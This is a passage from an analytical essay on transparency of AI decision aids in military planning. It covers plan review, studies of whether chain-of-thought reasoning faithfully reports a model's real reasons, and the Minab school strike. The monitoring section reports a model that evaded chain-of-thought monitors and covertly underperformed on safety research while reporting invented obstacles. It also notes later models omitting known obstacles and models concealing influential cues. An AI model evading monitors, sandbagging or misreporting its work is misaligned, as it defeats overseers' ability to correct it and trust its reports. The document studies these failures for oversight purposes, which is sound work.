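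The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. In the main test, models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answers appeared in a single document, but 33 percent of those that called for inference. They scored lowest, at 31 percent, on identifying the information the commander would need before deciding. Each analysis contained about three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as presenting a moderately confident judgment as a confirmed fact. The benchmark has no human-written analyses for comparison, so it does not show whether a staff under the same conditions would do better.

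About 60 percent of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions. This is the most important finding for transparency, because an explanation of what a plan contains will not reveal what it leaves out, such as the need to inspect the bridge after the flood. A checklist could help, but the models left things out even when given a list of the twelve parts of the analysis. A separate reviewer would have to check the finished draft against the situation.

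The different tasks probably explain much of the gap between 62 percent here and 97 percent in the Air Force trial. The best DASH tool started from data its makers had cleaned up, while the models in MA-Bench had to interpret conflicting documents. Planning tools may perform best after people have done much of the work of defining the problem.

### The time needed to check ten plans

The Air Force accounts don't include checking times. If a planner needed two minutes to check each plan, checking ten AI plans would take 20 minutes, four minutes longer than the staff in the second sprint took to write three plans.

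The staff's three plans may also need checking, which at the same rate would bring the staff's total to 22 minutes, slightly more than the AI's. Most of the apparent 400-fold advantage disappears whether or not the staff's plans are checked. If the planner asked the AI for only three plans, the AI's total would be just over six minutes, so much of the checking time comes from the number of plans.

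If each plan is viable with probability *v* and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* plans is bad is

1 − *vⁿ*.

If each of ten plans independently has a 97 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is not viable is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. That chance rises to about 65 percent when viability is 90 percent, and to about 97 percent when viability is 70 percent.

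However, the commander carries out only one of the ten plans. If the choice is unrelated to the errors, the chance of picking a bad plan is still 3 percent. That chance rises if errors make plans look better. For example, a plan that doesn't account for the cloud can use the nearest aircraft, so it may look faster than one that does. If a bad plan always looked best, the commander would choose one 26 percent of the time. If all ten plans rely on the same wrong load limit, they fail together, as headquarters that share one system do, and choosing a different one won't help.

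Rejecting a good plan also does less harm when there are many alternatives. In the earlier worked example, an officer who rejected the right crossing had to take the wrong one, but an officer with ten plans can choose another. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 60 percent of the bad plans and 20 percent of the good ones. On average, about eight of the ten remain, and the share of bad plans falls from 3 percent to about 1.5 percent. Strict review therefore does little harm, provided the plans do not all share a fault and the reviewer has time to read them.

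AI can draft more courses of action than people can review. Two companies in the second DASH sprint each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. At two minutes each, checking 6,000 solutions would take 200 hours. Battle managers would look mainly at the top of the list, so the rule that ranks the solutions would largely determine which ones they chose. The most useful explanation might then be how that rule works, including which factors it counts and which it leaves out.

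### Ways to reduce the burden

The table compares reading everything with three remedies. The times are illustrative and are based on the assumptions that automatic checks remove two of the ten plans, reading the differences takes 30 seconds for each plan after the first, and a short explanation takes 30 seconds per plan.

| Method | Time for ten plans | Errors it exposes best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
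| Read every plan in full | 20 minutes | Those the reader has the expertise to recognize | Too slow for urgent decisions |
| Automatic constraint checks | 16 minutes | Violations of written rules | Wrong or missing data |
| Show only the differences | 6.5 minutes | A flaw in a single plan | A flaw common to all the plans |
| Explain only the choices that matter | 5 minutes | A doubtful assumption behind a plan | An assumption missing from the software's records |

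Automatic checks are the obvious way to catch the error in Claude's example. A rule can reject an infrared weapon whenever the forecast shows cloud over the target, and it will apply to the six-thousandth solution as reliably as to the first. Simulation can find problems that no single rule covers, such as two units reaching a bridge at the same time. *IFPV* reports that its simulated tests improved plans' scores for suppressing the enemy by 31.8 percent compared with a traditional rule-based checker. But a simulator has to model weather to show that clouds will make a plan fail.

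Showing only the differences saves the most time when plans have much in common. If eight plans use the same bridge and vary only in the order of march, a planner can check the bridge once. The method depends on checking the common part carefully, because a bridge inspection omitted from all eight plans would not appear as a difference. It saves less time as the plans become more varied, and therefore more useful to a commander.

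An aid can identify which assumptions matter by changing each one and recalculating. The screen can leave out the river level if lowering it does not affect the ranking, but it should show the bridge's load limit at the top if a slightly lower limit would rule out the bridge. This is the most direct way to turn informational access into cognitive access, but it covers only the assumptions the software can vary.

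Reading less may also lead people to think less. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), some participants had to interact with the measures of a suggested route's quality, while others only looked at the suggestion. Those who interacted had more accurate shared situation awareness and performed better, though they liked the experience less. All the participants were novices, and the researchers designed the AI's errors to be detectable. The result still suggests that a planner should have to do something with the decisive assumption, such as confirming the date of the bridge survey, before approving a plan.

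A headquarters could combine these remedies. Software would first remove plans that break known rules. A planner would then check what the remaining plans have in common, spending most of the available time on this step because an error there would do the most harm. Finally, the screen would show the few assumptions that separate the plans.

### Less need for explanation, or more?

One reading of the trials is that explanation matters less when plans are good. If a tool's plans are viable 97 percent of the time and a staff's only 48 percent, a commander would do better to accept an unexplained AI plan than an unchecked human one. Most objections to the AI's plans would be mistaken, and considering them would delay the operation. This argument is strongest for narrow tasks such as matching weapons to targets, where the data are well organized and software can check most of the rules.

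The opposite reading is that speed makes explanation harder and more necessary. Staff officers who write a plan know why they rejected the alternatives, but a commander who receives ten plans in eight seconds has to learn this from the screen. The errors that remain are also subtle. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trials, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but also that many decisions are available and they arrive "faster and faster."

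Which reading applies depends partly on how commanders use the time they save. If they keep the old 16-minute schedule, they can spend about five minutes checking each of three AI plans, which is more scrutiny than the calculation above assumed. If they act within a minute, they can barely read one plan, and the laboratory experiments on time pressure suggest that a better display will not make up for the lost checking time.

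The second reading fits broader planning better for now. The 97 percent score comes from one tool with carefully prepared data, and MA-Bench shows that language models can leave out a lot when nobody has prepared the problem for them. Future DASH rounds could test both readings directly, since the Air Force already has working crews, a common interface and specialists who measure workload. It could run the deliberate-error test suggested earlier for approving an aid, and hide the tools' reasons in half the runs.

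## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones

Hiding the planning tools' reasons in half of the runs would test whether battle managers choose better when they can read them, but not whether those reasons had anything to do with the plans. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. The reasoning it reports doesn't have to be good, and an explanation made up entirely of true statements can still be unfaithful. People who demand access to an AI system's reasoning assume that there is a true account to display, which is the case for some of the software in a headquarters but doubtful for the rest.

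### Traces, heat maps and written reasoning

A rule-based planner's trace, like MYCIN's, lists the rules the program applied. Those rules are the program's reasoning, so the trace is faithful even if one of them relies on an outdated load limit.

Some researchers have tried to get the same guarantee from language models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it to produce the answer. Everything after the translation is faithful by construction. A staff could use this method to work out how much fuel a convoy needs, but not whether the enemy will commit its reserve, because nobody can write that question as a program. If the model mistranslates a question, the program will still accurately show how the software reached its answer, but it will answer the wrong question.

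A learned classifier has no such trace. Engineers explain its results afterward by applying a separate procedure to the finished model. One common procedure covers parts of an image, records how much the classifier's score changes, and displays the result as a heat map. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle a supply truck with 70 percent confidence. Confidence falls to 65 percent when the software covers the vehicle's canvas top and to 30 percent when it covers the road behind. An intelligence officer would want to know that the label depends mostly on the road.

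These explanations measure what the model does, so they are real evidence, but they can miss important factors. If the road and the canvas top are each enough to produce the label, covering one at a time changes nothing, and neither will appear important on the heat map. The heat map also shows only where the important pixels are, not what the classifier detected in them.

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI notes that this text helps the model reach its answer, much as scratch paper helps a person with long division. But the text may not include everything that affected the answer. An officer may not even see it, because many products show only a short rationale in the final answer, which can leave out much of the chain of thought.

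### Planting a cue

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, with its real reasons, because nobody has a readable list of those reasons. They therefore introduce a reason themselves. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint.

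In a headquarters, a tester could ask an aid whether a unit should cross a river at the ford or the bridge. If the aid recommends the ford, the tester could repeat the question with a note that the commander likes the bridge. If the aid then recommends the bridge but its reasoning discusses only crossing times, the reasoning is unfaithful because it omits the note that changed the recommendation.

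Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in 2025. The study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some hints appealed to an authority or to the model's own supposed earlier answer, and others offered an answer key obtained without permission. As Young reports, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 percent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 39 percent. Reasoning that left out these hints tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so the detail in a model's explanation does not show that the explanation is complete.

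Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 40 to 90 percent across the models and averaged 70 percent. The type of hint mattered more than model size, which explained almost none of the difference. In their reasoning, the models mentioned an unauthorized answer key 79 percent of the time, an expert's opinion 54 percent and their own supposed earlier answer 36 percent. The two lowest figures are for the influences most common in a headquarters, where an aid might encounter a senior officer's opinion or yesterday's version of the plan.

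The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning the hint. A different way of scoring the same answers raised the overall average from 70 to 83 percent. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single figure for a model.

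The faithfulness rate also excludes cases where a hint had no effect. The hints scored by Young's main judge changed the answer in about a third of the runs, so the reasoning concealed a decisive hint in roughly one run in ten.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords connected with the hints. They appeared in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave little room for it. Either way, an officer who reads only the final answer sees much less than a researcher who also reads the chain of thought.

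### Cues that arrive with the data

In most of these tests the hint is part of the question, but a headquarters aid gets much of its information from databases, messages and reports that no user typed in. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the source of the hint makes a difference. They gave 15 models contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a chain of emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

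For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came through the tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the cue. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A separate check on 11 of the models found that they could usually identify the preference, so a failure to understand the material does not explain these omissions.

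Let *C* be the share of answers that follow the cue and *V* the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. The share that follows the cue silently is

*C*(1 − *V*).

Answers followed the cue about half the time in every condition. If the share of those answers that acknowledged the cue (*V*) fell from 80 to 40 percent because the cue arrived in a document, answers that followed the cue without acknowledging it would rise from 10 to 30 in 100, although the model would be no more biased than before.

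Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15, though for one of those seven this was mainly because its reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning had mixed effects. Gema and colleagues tested personal leanings rather than facts about vehicles or bridges, so the size of the effect in a planning aid is unknown. But an aid that searches staff email could easily find evidence of such leanings, such as a commander's praise for bold plans throughout the week.

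### Reversed questions and deleted steps

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard tests. A model might answer yes both to "Is the bridge safer than the ford?" and to "Is the ford safer than the bridge?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general tendency to say yes may explain the answers better than the arguments do. Models that write out long reasoning did better but were not entirely faithful.

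Another method deletes a step from the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the reasoning of three out of four models was largely "decorative," meaning that deleting a step usually left the answer unchanged. These three depended more on their written steps when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praised the story and condemned the acting. Even then, deleting a step changed the answer only 28 to 35 percent of the time. For the fourth model, the figure was at least 66 percent on every task. Choosing a course of action usually involves conflicting evidence, so the written steps may matter somewhat more there. But this method has the same weakness as the heat map. If two reasons each justify the bridge, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, although both may have mattered.

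All these tests infer the model's reasons from its outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to examine those inner workings by translating the activity in a model's successive layers into words and training a classifier to spot where the written reasoning departs from that activity. This is still a research method, and its output is also an explanation after the fact.

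### Monitoring written reasoning in 2026

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch models that are about to do something harmful. They call a model monitorable to the degree that an overseer can identify such behavior. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning can omit a great deal and still reveal what the overseer is looking for.

Early in 2026 the outlook was fairly good, because most models had little control over their reasoning and so could not easily disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March study in which researchers told models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome." Most models managed this less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning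 was 10,000 characters long.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, stated that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial," as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

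OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where its researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

OpenAI expects the decline to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that better base models and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, can make their reasoning more controllable, but the March study found that one form of it greatly reduced control, so the effect of training is unsettled. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety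 experts worry about Astra's new design, mainly because other companies might extend it until no human can read the reasoning steps.

A report that OpenAI released on November 4 is closer to a staff officer's concerns. It says that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work than it could on AI safety research without telling the user. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI gave the model programming tasks that differed only in their names and descriptions. Astra completed 10 percent of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and 16 percent when it looked like AI capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem,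 the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to hold back. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

These tests used programming tasks and did not involve military aids, but planning aids also report on their own work. An aid might state that it rejected the ford because no depth readings were available, when it never opened the file. Newer models still have this problem. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the models released after Astra were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

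### The cost to an operator

Suppose a decision aid recommends a bridge crossing because it found emails in which the commander favors that option. Its stated rationale mentions only the crossing time and the load limit. The staff confirm that both figures are correct and report that an independent analysis supports the bridge, even though the aid based its recommendation on the commander's own opinion.

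The officers in this example have a rationale on the screen but lack informational access, because the rationale does not include the real reason for the output. They cannot tell from the text that this reason is missing. A clearer layout would not help and might make matters worse, since persuasive explanations already lead people to accept wrong advice.

The harm this does depends on how officers use the rationale. They can treat it as an argument and ask whether its statements are true and justify the crossing. What caused the recommendation then doesn't matter, just as it doesn't when a commander questions a staff officer. But officers may also use the rationale to predict how the aid will behave. If they read that the aid chose the bridge because it was faster, they may expect it to switch to the ford when the bridge becomes congested. If the emails caused the choice, the aid may not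 switch. An investigator who relied on the same rationale after a failed crossing would correct the speed estimates and leave the real fault uncorrected.

### Checks that do not depend on the rationale

Staff can check a good deal without believing anything the aid writes about itself.

| Check | How the staff do it | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Open the bridge survey and find the figure | Invented or misquoted facts | Whether the survey influenced the recommendation |
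| Data age | Read the date in the database record, not in the aid's text | Outdated information | A recent report that is false |
| Constraint checks | Run the plan through separate software with written limits | Plans that break a known rule | Limits that nobody wrote down |
| Sensitivity | Change one input and run the aid again | Stated reasons with no effect and unstated ones with a large effect | Inputs that nobody thinks of changing |
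| Past performance | Compare earlier advice with the results in similar cases | Conditions in which the aid often fails | Conditions it has never met |

Constraint checks give a language model's plan some of the reliability of a rule-based planner. Whatever the model's reasons for proposing a crossing, the checking software will reject it if the tank is too heavy for the bridge, and the software's trace will accurately show the staff why. Similarly, a log of the files the aid opened would show if it had falsely claimed to have looked for depth readings.

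Sensitivity tests, which change an input and rerun the aid, come closest to revealing the real reasons. OpenAI's "intervention evaluations" use the same logic. They make a controlled change to a model's surroundings and test whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning why its behavior changed. A staff can run a sensitivity test without reading the reasoning. If removing the commander's emails changes the recommendation from the bridge to the ford, the emails mattered, whatever the rationale contains. The staff must rerun the aid rather than ask a language model what it would have recommended, because its answer may not match what it would do.

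The staff may have to run the test several times, since a language model can give different answers to identical questions. Suppose the aid recommends the ford in 3 runs out of 10 with the emails included. If it recommends the ford once after the staff remove the emails, that is weak evidence that the emails mattered, because it would happen 30 percent of the time anyway. Three such recommendations in three runs would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time (0.3³). For urgent decisions, somebody would have to run these tests beforehand.

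Judging an aid by its past performance takes many cases. If an aid has been right in all 20 similar crossings, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 successes in 100 crossings, the upper limit is about 3 percent. Armed forces make few real river crossings under fire, so most of the cases would have to come from exercises and simulations. Someone also has to decide which cases are similar, and a rationale that misstates the aid's real reasons can mislead them. For example, if the aid's rationale was speed each time but it was actually following the commander's wishes, its record is a poor guide to how well it chooses crossings for speed.

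### Errors that an imperfect rationale still exposes

Supporters of written reasoning accept most of these findings but reply that an incomplete account is better than none. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, concede that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehavior, as does every other known method of oversight, and recommend using it alongside those methods. For example, the engineer who knows the flood weakened the bridge can still object to the stated load limit even if that limit played no part in the recommendation, because the bridge will collapse whatever the system's real reasons were.

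Rationales also carry some information through what they leave out. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that an improper influence decided and *a* the share of those whose rationale admits it. If no rationale admits an influence falsely, the chance that an influence lies behind a rationale that mentions none is

*r*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ra*).

Suppose *r* is 20 percent. If *a* is 70 percent, roughly Young's average for chains of thought, seeing no admission lowers the officer's suspicion from 20 to 7 percent. If *a* is 29 percent, the keyword figure for final answers, suspicion falls only to 15 percent. An admission is therefore strong evidence, but the lack of one is much less reassuring, especially when the officer reads only the final answer. Armed forces could reduce this problem by giving a trained analyst access to the full chain of thought where the developer allows it.

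Some evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning is most likely to disclose the worst influences on its answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. In Young's own results, the reasoning also mentioned the unauthorized answer key far more often than the expert's opinion. This pattern is useful for catching misconduct but less useful in a headquarters, where a commander's known preference looks harmless and can still determine the plan.

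Training may make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models that the researchers had not altered beforehand. However, the reward applies to the link between the reasoning and the answer, not the link between the inputs and the reasoning. Reasoning that predicts "bridge" perfectly could still omit the emails, so the staff would still have to remove the emails and run the aid again to check whether they affected the answer.

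## Incidents with deployed systems

A decision aid can faithfully report its reasons and still mislead its users if one of those reasons is false, as the river-crossing aid's 60-tonne load limit was. Similarly, an outdated record seems to have contributed to the missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the U.S. war with Iran. The U.S. military used the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets.

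### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall was built between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that the site had changed.

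The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the main finding of a preliminary military inquiry matched public evidence of U.S. responsibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, cited two more people who said the inquiry pointed to the U.S. military.

Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September, United Nations investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Hindustan Times'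 *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report is not binding.

Reports of the death toll vary:

| Reported toll | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | Students only |
| At least 168 | UN and Iranian officials, March | Everyone killed |
| 182 | Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| 156 | The prosecutor in Minab, early April | 120 students and 36 others |
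| More than 150 | Bloomberg, September | Everyone killed, including at least 123 children |

Some of the confusion arises because some reports give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives it as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The count came five weeks after the strike, so officials had more time to identify victims, which may explain why it is lower than some earlier figures.

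Most of these numbers come from Iranian authorities. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said nobody outside the government had confirmed the toll. The later counts are nevertheless consistent, at just over 150 deaths, about 120 of them children.

### What officials told Bloomberg

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account of it comes from Bloomberg, whose reconstruction ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials with direct involvement in the inquiry spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. They described a series of small failures:

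1. Years before the war, U.S. intelligence classified the site as an IRGC facility. Just Security attributes the label to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Nobody corrected it when the school became separate from the base.
2. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
3. In late February 2026, the administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalize targets. U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
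4. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven reduced work that had once taken hours to several minutes.
5. The site passed through a multi-stage review, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the classification stayed high throughout.
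6. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and the one at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one.

A civilian-harm review was not mandatory but had become routine. The review team would have mapped nearby civilians and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. The officials could not say whether this would have raised doubts about the school. They said the cuts only partly explained the missing review, because planners had also decided not to involve the team.

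The officials said that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If they did expect it, they may have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound. This would be a form of automation bias, and a display that did not show the age of its data could have encouraged it.

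Palantir, which makes Maven, rejects the blame. A spokesperson said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. So even if Palantir is right about the contract, its product may still have misled users.

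After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it, according to one person familiar with the matter. This person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The account gives no figures for missed errors or for sound targets that were flagged, so readers cannot judge how well the functions work.

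### Where the accounts conflict

In July, CNN had given a different account, reporting that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about information that needed checking, but that commanders set them aside to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of CNN's sources said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

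CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true. The alerts may have appeared where staff built up the target records, while people who later saw the targets in Maven saw no alert and assumed that none was needed. Senior commanders may also have known about the alerts when more junior staff did not. Neither account confirms these explanations. A better display might have helped if the alerts did not reach the reviewers, but if the commanders who approved the strike had read them, the problem was a lack of time or caution.

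CNN's sources added that analysts had updated the records on mobile and higher-threat targets before those on fixed sites. This order makes sense for tracking location, since fixed sites don't move, but it can leave records of how a building is used out of date.

Accounts of the AI's role also differ. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion. By September, officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. An outdated label is a human error, but it becomes more dangerous if people expect software to catch it.

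The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also unclear. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports shows that Claude recommended the school.

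The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports another reason for the attack. The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials Bloomberg cited emphasized the building's old classification. Planners could have relied on both, but a recent report about a commander would have made the age of the building's record seem less important.

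### An inquiry without a published report

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. By July, the Pentagon had delayed the final phase for months, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of a CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls the delayed part an intelligence review. However, officials cited by Bloomberg said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon may be conducting two reviews at different speeds, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

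In October, advisers to Hegseth said they planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official insisted the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House bill that would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the investigation unfinished.

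On November 22, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a page on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, still listed the causes as undisclosed. It also relays a report in The Atlantic that since March the Pentagon has refused to support congressional visits to the region without Hegseth's personal approval. Lawmakers have therefore had little chance to question the staff there directly.

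### What Maven shows its users

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one set of information for commanders. People use it to view operations, plan strikes and coordinate forces. According to Semafor, they can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping within a single program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior U.S. officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them.

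These descriptions cover Maven's functions but omit most of what matters for transparency. They leave out whether a user who opens a target can see when someone last checked its classification, which image the classification came from, or whether another system contains a conflicting note. They also omit how Maven ranks targets and whether it displays the reasons for the ranking.

The Minab incident shows the danger of combining intelligence into a single picture without identifying the sources. On such a picture, the symbol for an IRGC facility looks the same whether an analyst confirmed the identification yesterday or ten years ago.

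### Which information could have mattered

The following analysis is inference, because the public does not know what the reviewers of the Minab target had on their screens. It assumes that Bloomberg's sources correctly described the old classification and the unconnected note.

An account of the AI's reasoning would probably not have exposed the error. A faithful account might have stated that the site was an IRGC facility, that the IRGC's naval division was a high priority, and that a Tomahawk missile could reach the site. That reasoning follows from the record, which was wrong. The account could not have included the 2019 note if the software did not have it.

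| Information on the screen | What it might have shown | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's reasoning | An IRGC facility, high on the list of priorities | Little, because it repeats the false classification |
| Confidence | High | Might have discouraged checking |
| Age of the record | Nobody had checked the classification for years | Could have prompted a check, if there was time |
| Provenance | The old image behind the label, and every review's reliance on it | Could have shown what to check |
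| Conflicting records | An analyst noted changes in 2019 | Would have challenged the label directly |
| Checks not performed | No recent image comparison and no civilian-harm review | Could have stopped people from assuming that someone else had checked |

Provenance is more useful than a date alone because it also shows where agreement comes from. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who all rely on the same classification do not give independent opinions, just as headquarters that share one system do not. A display that traced every approval back to this record would have shown how little evidence there was. According to Semafor, without comparing new images with old ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

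An alert about the age of the data may not have been enough by itself. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. When so many records are old, the alert appears on both sound and unsound targets, and busy people learn to ignore it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 targets on a list of 1,000 are misclassified. An age alert appears on 600 targets, including 9 of the 10 errors, so only 1.5 percent of the alerts point to an error. At half an hour per target, checking all 600 would take 300 hours of staff time.

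Suppose the alert appears only when a record is old and a later image or note suggests that the site has changed. It might mark 40 targets, including 8 of the errors, so one alert in five would be correct, and the checks would take 20 hours. The age alert is about 1.5 times as likely to appear on a wrong target as on a right one, while the combined alert is about 25 times as likely. The combined alert misses one more error than the age alert, but a staff in a hurry might actually act on it.

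The combined alert works only if the software has access to the later note. The most valuable change at Minab might therefore have been connecting two databases, which has nothing to do with explaining AI. That would have provided informational access to the note, but a display would still have had to bring it to someone's attention. A selective alert could have provided this cognitive access.

Neither would have helped if commanders had decided to accept the risk. CNN's sources claim that commanders knew many records were out of date but went ahead to save time. A specific warning, such as "possible school, see note from 2019", would have been harder to dismiss than a general one, but commanders could still have ignored it.

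### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military operators trusted mistaken automated classifications long before armed forces used learned models for targeting. The U.S. Patriot air-defense system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them by programmed rules, and can engage them with little human action. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another Patriot missile destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

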